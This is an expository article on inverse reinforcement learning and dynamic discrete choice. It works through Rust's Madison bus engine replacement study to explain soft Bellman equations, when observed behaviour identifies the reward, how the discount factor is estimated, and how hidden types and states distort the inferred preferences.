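# Inverse reinforcement learning with unobserved state variables and high-dimensional states

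## What is observed, what is hidden, and what is the observer trying to infer?

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer has a record of what an agent did and in what circumstances, and tries to infer the reward function that the agent was pursuing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer instead specifies the reward, such as 1 for a win at chess and −1 for a loss, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible.

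Computer scientists and econometricians both work on this problem. Computer scientists took it up under its present name after a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, mostly to train machines from demonstrations when nobody can write the reward down. Econometricians had started more than a decade earlier, using dynamic discrete choice (DDC) models, which describe an agent who repeatedly picks from a finite set of actions while looking ahead. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In one of their examples, economists estimated what Danish households want from their cars, under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and then computed what a lower tax would do. In another, a team working with Google Maps data fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting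 recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Both kinds of work face the same two obstacles. People act on things the observer never recorded, and their circumstances come in too many combinations to list. Both are easiest to see in a small case, such as the field's standard example.

### A bus garage in Madison

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the Metropolitan Bus Company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, Zurcher chose whether to keep each bus's engine going with normal maintenance or replace it with a new or rebuilt one. He gave Rust the maintenance records of 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, with a monthly odometer reading and a diary of repairs for each bus. Rust estimated his model on 8,156 monthly observations from the 104 most recently bought buses. Replacing an engine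 cost $9,499 in parts and labour on the newer of these 104 buses and $7,513 on the older ones, which dated from 1975.

The records did not show the cost of continuing to run an old engine. Part of that cost is maintenance, for which Rust had no figures. Another part is Zurcher's own sense of what a breakdown costs in lost passengers and goodwill, which is not in any ledger. But his decisions are evidence about the cost, since a manager who replaces engines early presumably thinks old ones are expensive to run.

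Zurcher replaced engines in the newer buses 57,600 miles and 14.6 months sooner, on average, than in the 1975 buses, even though the newer buses' engines cost about a quarter more to replace. This may be because, by Rust's estimates, Zurcher saw the monthly cost of running a newer bus as rising by 3.75 dollars for every 5,000 miles on the engine, compared with 1.70 dollars for an older bus. At that rate, a newer bus with 300,000 miles on its engine would cost 225 dollars a month more to run than one with a fresh engine. In a footnote, Rust called his exercise the "inverse" of the usual one in operations research, where the analyst starts from the costs and derives the best replacement rule.

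Rust estimated the costs Zurcher weighed, rather than just tabulating how often he replaced engines at each mileage, in order to make what economists call a counterfactual, a prediction of behaviour or welfare in an environment that differs from the one observed. Engine prices had hardly moved over the period, so a regression of replacements on prices would have had too little variation to estimate how Zurcher responded to price. With an estimate of the costs, Rust could compute what Zurcher would do at a price he had never faced.

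### The decision model

Researchers in both literatures model such a problem as a Markov decision process. The *state*, s, is everything about the present that affects the agent's payoff and what happens next. Rust divided the mileage since the last engine replacement into 90 bins of 5,000 miles, and the bin is the recorded state. The *action*, a, is to keep or replace the engine. *Transition probabilities*, p(s′|s,a), give the chance of each state next month. A newer bus that kept its engine had a probability of 0.30 of staying in its bin, 0.69 of moving up one bin and 0.01 of moving up two. Replacing the engine reset the mileage to zero.

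The *reward*, r(s,a), is what the agent gets this month. For Zurcher it is minus the running cost if he keeps the engine, and minus the replacement cost if he replaces it. Rust set the running cost of a fresh engine to zero, because only the change in cost with mileage affects the choice. The *discount factor*, β, lies between 0 and 1 and is how much a dollar next month is worth relative to a dollar now. A *policy*, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state, and the best policy maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards.

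Most of what follows turns on one further quantity, the *choice-specific value* Q(s,a): the reward of taking action a in state s plus the expected discounted value of acting well afterwards. If the recorded state were all that mattered to the agent, it would satisfy the Bellman equation

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) ],

where the expectation runs over the next state s′. The equation defines Q in terms of itself. A computer can solve it by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side over and over, since each pass shrinks the error by at least the factor β.

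The inferred costs depend heavily on the discount factor, β. Rust used 0.9999 a month for his main estimates and found that 0.98 or 0.999999 fitted about equally well. He also tried β = 0, which describes a manager who cares only about the current month. Such a manager would replace an engine only when that month's running cost exceeded the whole price of a replacement, so running costs must climb steeply to explain the replacements in the records. On the newer buses they would have to rise by roughly 126 dollars per 5,000 miles, over thirty times the estimate with β = 0.9999. The model with β = 0.9999 fitted the newer buses significantly better than the model with β = 0 (p = 0.03), but its advantage on the 1975 buses fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, a replication, found some discrepancies in how Rust and later users had processed the data,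 which changed the estimates modestly and left the p-values essentially the same.

### Why a perfect optimiser looks random

As it stands, though, the model cannot explain Zurcher's replacements. The maximum in the Bellman equation selects one action at each mileage, so the best policy is to keep an engine until it reaches a fixed mileage and then replace it. Zurcher replaced engines at mileages ranging from 82,400 to 387,300. These replacements have probability zero under a fixed threshold, whatever the costs, so the observer has no basis for preferring one cost function to another.

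The usual fix is to solve the model and then add an error term to the predicted choice. Rust thought this inconsistent, because the agent then optimises in the theory but departs from the optimum at random in the statistics. He instead made the error a part of the state that Zurcher could see and the observer could not. Each month, each action a has a *choice shock*, ε(a), which is added to its reward. A bad shock to keeping might be a failed component that sends the bus into the shop, and a good one might be a driver's report that the bus is running smoothly. A bad shock to replacing might be that every service bay is full.

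Zurcher picks the action with the larger Q(s,a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is the shock for action a. His choice is deterministic given the mileage and the shocks. The observer sees only the mileage, so to the observer Zurcher replaces the engine with some probability, called the *conditional choice probability* (CCP) of replacing at that mileage.

To calculate that probability Rust assumed that the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, also called the type 1 extreme value distribution. A Gumbel variable with location ν falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−(x−ν))), and its mean is ν + 0.577. The reason for choosing it is what happens when one takes the larger of several. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the steps. The largest of several independent variables falls below x only if all of them do, so one multiplies their probabilities. Multiplying exponentials adds their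 exponents, which gives exp(−exp(−x) Σ exp ν). That is again a Gumbel distribution, now with location log Σ exp ν. If the shocks have mean zero, the expected value of being in state s, before the month's shocks arrive, is therefore

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a).

Putting this in place of the maximum turns the Bellman equation into the *soft Bellman equation*:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[ log Σₐ′ exp Q(s′,a′) ].

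A standard integral over the same distribution gives the chance that action a comes out on top. This is the softmax rule, which economists know as the multinomial logit:

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σₐ′ exp Q(s,a′).

For the 1975 buses, Rust's estimated probability of replacement rises slowly with mileage and levels off at about 7 per cent a month. (When Zurcher was shown several candidate curves, he picked the ones that flattened at 7 or 8 per cent as most like his own practice.) By the softmax rule, a 7 per cent chance means that the Q-value of keeping exceeds that of replacing by log(0.93/0.07), or 2.59. This gap is in the units of the shocks, which Rust converted into dollars by matching the estimated replacement cost to the actual one. For these buses a unit is worth about 746 dollars, so the gap is about 1,930 dollars and the standard deviation of each monthly shock is a little under 1,000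 dollars. The shocks are large compared with the effect of mileage, since 5,000 miles add only 1.70 dollars to the monthly running cost in the model, which suggests that much of Zurcher's reasoning depended on things other than the odometer reading.

The observer can use choice frequencies to infer the differences in Q between actions, and use those differences to infer rewards. But many different rewards imply the same frequencies, so the observer needs a further assumption to rule any of them out.

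### The same equations from an agent that randomises

Computer scientists derived these formulas differently. In maximum-entropy IRL, the agent chooses the action probabilities directly, without any shocks, and gets a bonus for spreading them out. The bonus is the entropy of the policy, H(π) = −Σ π log π, which is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and largest when all actions are equally likely. In reinforcement learning, the bonus is useful because it keeps an algorithm trying every action.

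In a given state, the agent picks probabilities π(a), which must sum to one, to maximise Σ π(a) Q(s,a) + H(π). Setting the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero gives Q(s,a) − log π(a) = constant, so π(a) is proportional to exp Q(s,a), which is the softmax rule. Substituting this back into the objective gives log Σ exp Q(s,a), the same V(s) as before, and the soft Bellman equation follows.

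The entropy bonus in one model equals the average unseen payoff in the other. Zurcher takes an action when its shock is favourable, so the shocks attached to the actions he takes are better than average. For Gumbel shocks, the mean shock of an action in the months when he takes it is exactly −log π(a|s). At a 7 per cent replacement probability, that is 2.66 units, or about 2,000 dollars, for replacing and 0.07 units for keeping. Weighted by how often each action occurs, the average is 0.25, which is the entropy of a 7-to-93 split.

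Kang proves in general that a model with Gumbel shocks of unit scale and mean zero and a model with a weight of 1 on entropy produce the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution of recorded histories when they share a reward and discount factor. If the shocks have a different mean, every Q value shifts by the same constant and the policy does not change. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) uses this result to present a single estimator for both fields.

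An observer therefore cannot distinguish an optimiser with unseen reasons from an agent that randomises using any record of states and actions alone. The two readings still differ on what would be lost if the company took the decision away from Zurcher and replaced engines by lottery, with the same 7 per cent odds. In the DDC reading, the lottery would cost about 190 dollars per bus in that month at these figures, because it ignores the broken components and the full service bays. In the entropy reading it would cost nothing, because his choices were already exactly as random as the lottery. An observer who also had the shop diary and the bay schedule could separate the two readings, since these records would make an optimiser's choices easier to predict but not a randomiser's.

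The DDC interpretation seems more natural when the agents are people. Rawat and Rust say it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. They also mention a third interpretation, due to Matějka and McKay, in which entropy measures the effort of finding out which option is better, but that derivation covers only a single choice, not a sequence.

### What can be hidden

Choice shocks are the unobserved variables that cause an observer the least difficulty, because of what the standard model assumes about them. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2007), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models*, describe these assumptions. The shocks are added to the reward, are independent from one period to the next, and affect the next recorded state only through the action. In a model of retirement, for instance, a shock might be a passing change in how much somebody wants leisure.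 It could also be a bout of illness, but only if the illness doesn't affect next year's health except through the decision to retire.

These conditions let the observer average out the shocks and solve for Q using only the recorded states, but they are easy to doubt. A referee pointed out to Rust that full service bays would delay several buses in the same month, so their shocks would be correlated. Rust agreed but considered this a minor problem compared with the assumption that shocks do not persist.

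A *hidden type* is a permanent, unrecorded characteristic that affects an agent's choices. For example, a bus may have been defective from the day it arrived. In Keane and Wolpin's study of young men's careers, which Aguirregabiria and Mira use as an example, the type is a set of skills that each man has at sixteen, known to him but not to the researchers. Because the type is permanent, last year's choice of occupation helps to predict this year's even among men with the same schooling and experience. Rust found a sign of something similar among the buses. Last month's decision helped to predict this month's for the newer buses but not clearly for the 1975 ones, and he suspected lasting differences between individual buses. If there are only a few types, the ordinary model still holds within each one, and the probability of a whole career is a weighted average over the types.

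A *hidden state* persists too, but it changes over time. One example is the true wear of an engine, which a good mechanic can hear but an odometer does not measure. Wear builds up over months and disappears when the engine is replaced, so the agent's actions affect it. The observer has to allow for every path the hidden state may have taken. Even a condition with only two levels has 2¹²⁰ (about 10³⁶) possible paths over ten years of monthly records. Formulas that work forward month by month avoid listing these paths, but the recorded state alone no longer summarizes what the agent knew when he chose.

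Sometimes the agent cannot see the variable either. *Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) reworks the bus problem so that the engine is in either good or bad condition, and the manager has only signals of its condition, such as mileage and inspection results. He acts on a *belief*, the probability he gives to the good condition, and his expected maintenance cost is the average of the costs in the two conditions, weighted by that belief. Replacing the engine makes the condition good for certain. The observer needs to reconstruct the manager's belief, which can explain his decisions even if it is wrong about the engine. This is feasible if the observer has the same signals and knows how the manager learns from them. If the manager also used a signal the observer lacks, such as the sound of the engine, his belief is partly hidden from the observer.

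The record can also have gaps, where a variable that could have been recorded is missing for some cases or periods. Rust's data begin in December 1974, but the company had bought two groups of buses in 1972. The data end in May 1985, when 49 buses had not yet had a replacement, so the mileage at which they eventually had one is unknown. In the careers study, the researchers see a man's wage only in the occupation he chose, which is probably one that suited him. Gaps also make the other problems worse. When a history starts partway through, the state in its first recorded month already reflects the agent's hidden type, and the observer has to model that link as well. Econometricians call this the initial conditions problem.

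### Too many states

Rust solved the garage problem with 90 mileage bins in about a minute on an IBM PC. With 175 narrower bins he got practically the same replacement probabilities, so a coarse grid is good enough for a single variable. But adding variables makes the grid much larger. Suppose the observer also wanted to include the age of the bus, its route, the oil pressure, the season and other variables, ten in all, with ten grid points for each. There would then be 10¹⁰, or ten billion, states. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, which Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming, called the *curse of dimensionality*.

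The amount of computation grows even faster. According to Rawat and Rust, one pass of the Bellman equation takes about |A||S|² operations, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With two actions and ten billion states, that is 2 × 10²⁰ operations, or more than two days on a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second. Policy iteration needs the fewest passes, but each one takes about |S|³ operations, or some thirty million years on the same machine. Inference multiplies the computation, because the standard approach solves the problem again for every reward function the observer tries.

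Special structure can greatly reduce these figures. For example, a bus in a given mileage bin can reach only a few other bins by the next month, and Rust noted that a method exploiting this would cut his computing time by at least half. But Chow and Tsitsiklis proved in 1989 that for problems with continuous variables, the work needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables, whatever the algorithm.

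There would also be too little data, even with a faster computer. Rust's 8,156 observations would cover fewer than one in a million of the ten billion states. The observer would have no choice frequencies for the rest, so any conclusions about them would have to come from assumptions about how states resemble each other.

Recording more of the hidden variables makes the state space larger, because each added variable multiplies the number of states. Leaving a variable hidden does not avoid the extra computation, since a model that allows for a hidden state with ten levels must still solve the agent's problem at each level. If the agent is also uncertain about the hidden state, its belief becomes another state variable. Even if the engine can only be good or bad, the agent's belief that it is good can take any value between 0 and 1.

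## When does behaviour determine the reward if every state variable is seen?

Suppose there are few states, the records include everything except the choice shocks, and they are long enough to give every choice probability and transition probability exactly. Even then, more than one reward could have produced the data, so econometricians say that the data do not *identify* the reward.

The softmax rule shows why. Comparing two actions in the same state gives

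log π(a|s) − log π(a′|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′).

The choices show how much better one action is than another in a given state, but not how good it is to be in that state. This matters because every Q-value includes the value of the states that follow. An observer who doesn't know how good it is to have an engine at 100,000 miles can't tell whether Zurcher keeps one at 95,000 because this month's reward is high or because he expects high rewards later.

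Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, compare the number of unknown rewards with the number of independent choice probabilities. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The choice probabilities in each state sum to one, so the data supply only n(k−1) independent numbers, n fewer than the number of rewards. Rust's garage has 90 mileage bins and two actions, which gives 180 unknown rewards but only 90 replacement probabilities.

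### The rewards that fit equally well

Since V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), the softmax rule is the same as Q(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a|s). Putting this into the soft Bellman equation and solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − β E[V(s′)].

The observer knows π but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that V can be any function of the state. Each choice of V gives exactly one reward, and an agent with that reward behaves as the data show. The n missing numbers are the n values of V.

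It follows that if a reward r fits the data, the others that fit are

r(s,a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where h is any function of the state. This change is called *reward shaping*, and Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that it leaves optimal behaviour unchanged. The reason is that the added terms cancel over time. Each month the agent gains βh(s′) and loses h(s), and the next month it loses the h(s′) that it has just gained. Over a whole history only −h(s₀) remains, which depends on where the agent started and not on anything it did.

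The simplest choice is V = 0, which gives r(s,a) = log π(a|s). As Rawat and Rust point out, this *log-policy reward* fits every data set perfectly because it only restates the choice probabilities. It contains no information about what engines cost, so a perfect fit is not evidence that a reward is the right one.

The same goes for the discount factor, β. In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring and Daljord (2018) draw on Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar's 2002 result that, for any β of at least 0 but less than 1, some reward explains the data perfectly. Rust's finding that a β of 0.9999 fitted the newer buses better than 0 depends on his assumption that running costs rise linearly with mileage. If he had allowed a separate running cost for each of the 90 mileage bins, both values would have fitted equally well.

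### Two good fits, two predictions

This matters for counterfactuals, though not if the observer only wants to imitate Zurcher in the same garage. A small invented example shows why. Once a year the manager looks at each engine, which has either low or high mileage. If he keeps a low-mileage engine, it has a 25 per cent chance of having high mileage by next year. A high-mileage engine stays that way until he replaces it, and after a replacement the bus starts the next year with low mileage. The discount factor is 0.9. The observer knows that the manager replaces 5 per cent of low-mileage engines and 50 per cent of high-mileage ones.

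The table gives three rewards, in units of the choice shocks, that produce exactly these percentages. With the *running-cost reward*, a replacement costs the same at either mileage, and high-mileage engines are expensive to run. With the *bonus reward*, running an engine costs nothing at any mileage, but the manager gets a bonus for replacing a high-mileage one. The third is the log-policy reward. The last column gives the share of high-mileage engines the manager would replace if the buses moved to longer routes and the chance of going from low to high mileage doubled to 50 per cent.

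| Reward | Keep, low mileage | Keep, high mileage | Replace, low mileage | Replace, high mileage | High-mileage engines replaced on longer routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running-cost | 0 | −1.39 | −3.46 | −3.46 | 38% |
| Bonus | 0 | 0 | −2.50 | +1.78 | 59% |
| Log-policy | −0.05 | −0.69 | −3.00 | −0.69 | 50% |

The predictions differ even in direction. If high-mileage engines are expensive to run, the manager replaces fewer engines when routes get longer, because a new engine won't stay new for long and is therefore a worse purchase. If he wants the bonus, he replaces more, because longer routes let him earn it more often. With the log-policy reward, V is zero whatever the transition probabilities are, so the model predicts that he never reacts to a change in them.

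The bonus reward is hard to believe, but what speaks against it is general knowledge about engines. Nothing in the manager's choices does.

This example is consistent with Ng's result, which holds in every environment. Ng's shaping term depends on the state that the agent actually reaches, so it adjusts when the transition probabilities change. The rewards in the table depend only on the current mileage and the action, so the differences between them still reflect the old 25 per cent chance after the routes change.

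### Fixing the reward of one action

The traditional remedy in econometrics is an *anchor action*, an action whose reward the observer assumes to know in every state. This supplies the n missing numbers. Kang sets out Magnac and Thesmar's proof that it is enough. For the anchor action, the formula for the reward becomes

V(s) = r(s,anchor) − log π(anchor|s) + β E[V(s′)],

with the expectation taken over what follows the anchor action. This is one linear equation per state, with only V unknown, and it has a single solution. With V in hand, the formula gives the reward of every other action.

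In the miniature garage, suppose the observer knows that replacing the engine costs 3.46 at either mileage. Replacing also always leads to a low-mileage engine, so its Q-value is the same in both states. V is therefore higher at low mileage than at high mileage by log(0.50/0.05), or 2.30. At high mileage the manager keeps and replaces the engine equally often, so the two actions have equal Q-values. The cost of running the engine must then equal the cost of replacing it minus the discounted gain from having a low-mileage one. That is 3.46 − 0.9 × 2.30, or 1.39, as in the table.

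The assumption may be wrong, and we could not tell from the data. Suppose a high-mileage engine fetches one unit less in part exchange than a low-mileage one. Replacing it then costs one unit more, and a reward that allows for this fits the original choices just as well. But with this reward, the manager would replace 33 per cent of high-mileage engines on the longer routes instead of 38. This error is modest, but the bonus reward also comes from an anchor, which sets the reward for keeping an engine to zero.

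Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". They have different uses in mind. An anchor cannot worsen the fit, because whatever the choice probabilities are, some reward that satisfies the anchor will match them, but it can make a prediction wrong. It is most convincing when one action has a known payoff, as when a customer leaves a service for good and gets nothing more from it.

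*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that behaviour determines the reward if the observer knows the average reward in each state under some fixed reference policy, even without knowing the reward of any particular action. A separate data set with recorded rewards could supply those averages.

### Restricting the form of the reward

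Another approach is to give the reward a formula with only a few parameters. Rust's model has linear running costs and a single replacement cost, so it uses two cost parameters to fit 90 replacement probabilities. Unlike an anchor, the formula can therefore be tested against the data.

But passing that test doesn't make a formula correct. The running-cost and bonus rewards each have two free parameters, and each fits the miniature garage perfectly. In larger models, too, the formula determines how the observer divides an action's appeal between present reward and future value. Van der Laan and colleagues warn that a wrong formula can bias both the estimated reward and the counterfactuals that depend on it.

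Computer scientists often assume instead that the reward depends only on the state, not on the action. This may suit a robot whose task is to reach a certain place, but it doesn't suit a garage, where replacing an engine costs money. No such reward fits the manager's behaviour in the miniature garage. If one did, his even split at high mileage would mean that he valued both mileages equally, and he would then have no reason to prefer keeping a low-mileage engine.

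Even where the assumption is true, it may not be enough to determine the reward. Kang examines adversarial IRL, in which a classifier learns to tell the expert's moves from an imitator's, and the imitator learns to fool it. When training succeeds completely, the classifier's learned score is log π(a|s), which the observer could have obtained from choice frequencies. To recover the reward from this score, the method's theory requires that the reward depend only on the state, that transitions be deterministic, and that the states connect in certain ways.

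### Watching the agent somewhere else

The observer can also look for more data of a different kind. Suppose two agents have the same reward but face different transition probabilities or have different discount factors. The formula for the reward holds for each of them, so

log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − β₁E₁[V₁(s′)] = log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − β₂E₂[V₂(s′)].

Each state and action gives one such equation, so there are nk equations and 2n unknown values of V. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant, which has no effect on behaviour.

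*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives *enough* an exact meaning in terms of shaping. If a shaping term in the first environment changes the reward in the same way as another shaping term in the second, the changed reward fits both agents as well as the original does, and the observer cannot choose between the two rewards. Identification requires that only trivial shaping terms, which add a constant, can produce the same change in both environments.

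Doubling the wear in the miniature garage meets the condition. If the manager replaced 38 per cent of high-mileage engines on the longer routes, an observer could rule out the bonus reward. If the manager replaced 59 per cent, the observer could rule out the running-cost reward.

A much smaller change would also meet the condition but would be of little practical use. If the chance of reaching high mileage rose only from 25 to 26 per cent, the manager would replace 49.4 per cent of high-mileage engines under the running-cost reward and 50.5 per cent under the bonus reward. The observer would need nearly 9,000 decisions about high-mileage engines for that gap to be twice the standard error, compared with about twenty when the wear doubles. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that when the equations are close to degenerate, small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors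 in the reward.

The method also assumes that the reward is the same in both places. If the observer compares two garages with different managers, one manager may mind breakdowns more, and the observer would mistake this difference in preferences for evidence about a shared reward. Comparing the same manager before and after a change of routes is safer.

Full identification may not always be necessary. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies several experts in different environments. According to Rawat and Rust, it proves that if the transition probabilities are sufficiently independent, a learned reward carries over to new environments even when the data don't fully identify it.

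A known end date can also help identify the reward within a single environment. As the end approaches, the agent has less future to consider, so its choices change even though its reward doesn't. Cao and colleagues show that these changes can identify a reward that stays constant over time if the observer knows what the agent gets at the end and the available actions lead to varied enough paths through the states.

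### Finding the discount factor

So far we have treated β as known. Researchers often assume a value such as 0.95, but estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely between settings.

The usual way to estimate β is to find something that changes the agent's future without changing its present reward. Abbring and Daljord list examples from applied work, including the expected resale price of a textbook and the expected quality of future games for a console. If buyers respond to these, they must care about the future, and the strength of the response should show how much. Economists call the assumption that the present reward stays the same an *exclusion restriction*.

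In the miniature garage, suppose that some low-mileage buses go on a harder route for a single year. The route raises their chance of reaching high mileage from 25 to 50 per cent but doesn't affect this year's running cost. A manager who ignored the future would still replace 5 per cent of their engines. For a manager who looks ahead, the route lowers the value of keeping an engine by β × 0.25 × 2.30, where 2.30 is again the difference in value between low and high mileage when replacement costs the same at both. He would replace 8.1 per cent with β = 0.9 and 7.7 per cent with β = 0.8. The observer could easily tell that he looks ahead, but would need a lot of data to tell whether β is 0.9 or 0.8.

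Here each replacement rate corresponds to only one value of β. Abbring and Daljord prove that this is true of *renewal* problems, where some action resets the state as engine replacement does, and of problems where the agent decides when to stop for good. In general, β also affects the value of the states the agent might reach, so the equation for β is no longer linear. It may have several solutions, though only finitely many if the observer rules out values close to 1. Applied researchers have often missed this and cited Magnac and Thesmar for the claim that such a restriction gives a single answer. But Magnac and Thesmar's result requires a different restriction, which compares two artificial sequences of choices and is hard to justify in practice.

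A model of people who are especially impatient about today has two discount parameters, one that applies to any delay and one that applies to each further period. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the observer then needs at least two exclusion restrictions.

### Predictions that need no remedy

Some counterfactual predictions are the same for every reward that fits the observed behaviour, so the observer can make them without an anchor or a second environment. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), who found that predictions of behaviour and welfare can be sensitive to the identifying assumptions, but that important classes of these predictions are not.

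An observer who knows the reward only up to a shaping term can still predict the effect of adding a known amount to it. Adding the same amount to two rewards that differ by a shaping term leaves that difference unchanged, so they still imply the same behaviour. In the miniature garage, adding one unit to the reward for replacing an engine raises replacements of high-mileage engines from 50 to 61 per cent under all three rewards.

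We can't reliably predict the effect of changing part of the reward by a percentage, because the prediction depends on which reward we assume. Halving running costs would reduce those replacements to 20 per cent under the running-cost reward but would change nothing under the bonus reward, where running costs are already zero.

Rust's original question, about a change in the price of engines, is of the safe kind, but the subsidy above is in units of the shocks, and choices alone do not determine how many dollars a unit is worth. Rust converted units into dollars by matching his estimated replacement cost to the actual one, which makes sense only if his estimate measures the price. Under the bonus reward, replacing a high-mileage engine has no cost, so there is nothing to match.

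Van der Laan and colleagues also show that a shaping term changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so it cancels when the observer compares two policies. The observer can therefore use the log-policy reward in place of the true one and still get the correct difference in value between any two policies. They then construct confidence intervals for these differences when the estimates come from machine-learning methods.

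The result also holds when an agent adapts to losing some of its options. Suppose the company forbids the manager to replace low-mileage engines. A new engine is now worth slightly less to him because he can't renew it early, so he replaces 48.5 per cent of high-mileage engines instead of 50. For a bus that starts with low mileage, the ban lowers his discounted value, including the shocks, by 0.36 units. All three rewards give these figures, including the log-policy reward, which can be estimated just by counting how often he replaced engines at each mileage.

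These comparisons are valid only for the transition probabilities and discount factor behind the original choices. They can't show what the ban would cost on the longer routes, or what it would cost an owner who gives more weight to the future than the manager does.

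## What does a hidden variable do to the inferred reward, and can the data reveal it?

So far, the observer has recorded everything except the choice shocks, which do not persist. An unrecorded variable that does persist can lead the observer to infer a preference that no agent has.

Suppose a garage buys 200 new buses, and half are lemons. The manager knows which ones, but the records don't include this. Each year he replaces the engine with probability 0.4 in a lemon and 0.1 in a sound bus, whatever the engine's age. In the first year he replaces 25 per cent of the engines, which leaves 60 lemons and 90 sound buses with their first engine. In the second year he replaces 24 of the 60 and 9 of the 90, or 22 per cent. The replacement rate among the remaining first engines is 19 per cent in the third year and 17 in the fourth, and it keeps falling towards 10.

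An observer who doesn't know about the lemons sees a manager who becomes more reluctant to replace an engine as it ages. Suppose the observer assumes that a replacement costs the same at every age, which makes replacement the anchor action. The reward for running an engine of age n is then

r(keep, n) = constant + log[(1 − pₙ)/pₙ] + β log pₙ₊₁,

where pₙ is the replacement rate at age n in the pooled records. With β = 0.9, running costs seem to fall by about 0.05 units of the choice shocks with each year of age. A very old engine seems 0.39 units a year cheaper to run than a new one. But for lemons alone, or sound buses alone, pₙ is constant and the formula gives the same running cost at every age. The manager has no liking for old engines. The old engines are just mostly in sound buses.

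The mistake leads to bad predictions. If the company fitted three-year-old second-hand engines to buses chosen at random, the observer would expect the manager to replace 17 per cent of them in the first year, but the manager would actually replace 25 per cent. If running costs did rise with age, the same selection effect would hide part of the rise.

### Hidden variables that change what happens next

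Being a lemon affected only the manager's choices. If a hidden variable also affects how the recorded state changes, the observer gets the transition probabilities wrong as well.

In the miniature garage from the previous section, the manager replaces 5 per cent of low-mileage engines and 50 per cent of high-mileage ones. Suppose half the low-mileage records come from buses on a long route, with a 40 per cent chance of reaching high mileage by the next year. The other half come from buses on a short route, where the chance is 10 per cent. An observer who doesn't know the routes estimates a chance of 25 per cent, which is wrong for every bus.

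The inferred reward is wrong even if the manager makes the same choices on both routes, so that pooling doesn't change the choice probabilities. If low-mileage engines cost nothing to run and replacement costs the same at either mileage, the observer infers a running cost of 1.39 for high-mileage engines. The correct costs are 1.70 on the long route and 1.08 on the short one. On the long route, keeping a low-mileage engine is less attractive because it will probably wear soon. The manager still rarely replaces one, so replacement must cost him more than the observer thinks. He replaces half the high-mileage engines despite this higher cost, so they must also be more expensive to run.

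A hidden variable can also change how much an agent cares about something, which a choice shock cannot do because it is only added to the reward. Aguirregabiria and Mira discuss a retirement model in which choice shocks are the only unrecorded influences, so two people with the same recorded circumstances must value extra consumption equally. If they actually value it differently, the model must attribute their different retirement dates to something else, and its estimate of their risk aversion may be wrong.

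### Why one choice per bus is not enough

With one year of records, the observer knows only that the manager replaced 25 per cent of the engines. This fits both a fleet that is half lemons and a fleet of identical buses, each with a replacement probability of 0.25. Records on more buses would not distinguish the two explanations. The same problem arises in any data with a single choice from each agent, including ratings with one comparison from each human rater.

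A second year of data shows that the buses differ. If they were identical, the manager would replace the engine in both years in 6.25 per cent of them. With the lemons, he does so in 8.5 per cent, the average of 0.4² and 0.1². But many other mixtures give the same figures, such as a fleet in which 10 per cent of the buses have a replacement probability of 0.7 and the rest 0.2. A third year of data distinguishes the two fleets, because the manager replaces the engine three years running in 3.25 per cent of buses in the fleet with lemons and 4.15 per cent in the other.

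The observer can calculate the two types directly from these frequencies, by arranging them in two matrices (with a semicolon between rows):

A = [ 1, 0.25 ; 0.25, 0.085 ]

B = [ 0.25, 0.085 ; 0.085, 0.0325 ]

Each entry of A is the average of 1, p or p² over the types, where p is a type's replacement probability. The corresponding entry of B averages the same quantity multiplied by p. Multiplying B by the inverse of A cancels what the two matrices share and leaves a matrix whose eigenvalues are the replacement probabilities. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it doesn't change. Here the eigenvalues solve t² − 0.5t + 0.04 = 0, so they are 0.1 and 0.4. The average replacement probability is 0.25, so half the buses are lemons. If all the buses were alike, A would have no inverse and the method would correctly stop, since there would be only one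 type to find.

The repeated choices must also be comparable. Suppose the observer follows each bus only until its first replacement. Most buses then supply several choices, each at a different engine age. A fleet of identical buses whose replacement rate really fell from 25 to 22 to 19 per cent would produce the same records.

Replacement rates for second engines distinguish the two fleets. In the identical fleet, every new engine has a 25 per cent chance of being replaced in its first year. In the fleet with lemons, a bus that needed a new engine after one year has an 80 per cent chance of being a lemon, so there is a 34 per cent chance that the manager replaces its next engine in the first year.

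### What it takes to find permanent types

Economists call a population made up of a limited number of types in unknown proportions a *finite mixture*. In *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009) worked out when the choices and recorded states of such a population determine each type's share and choice probabilities. They assumed no formula for those probabilities.

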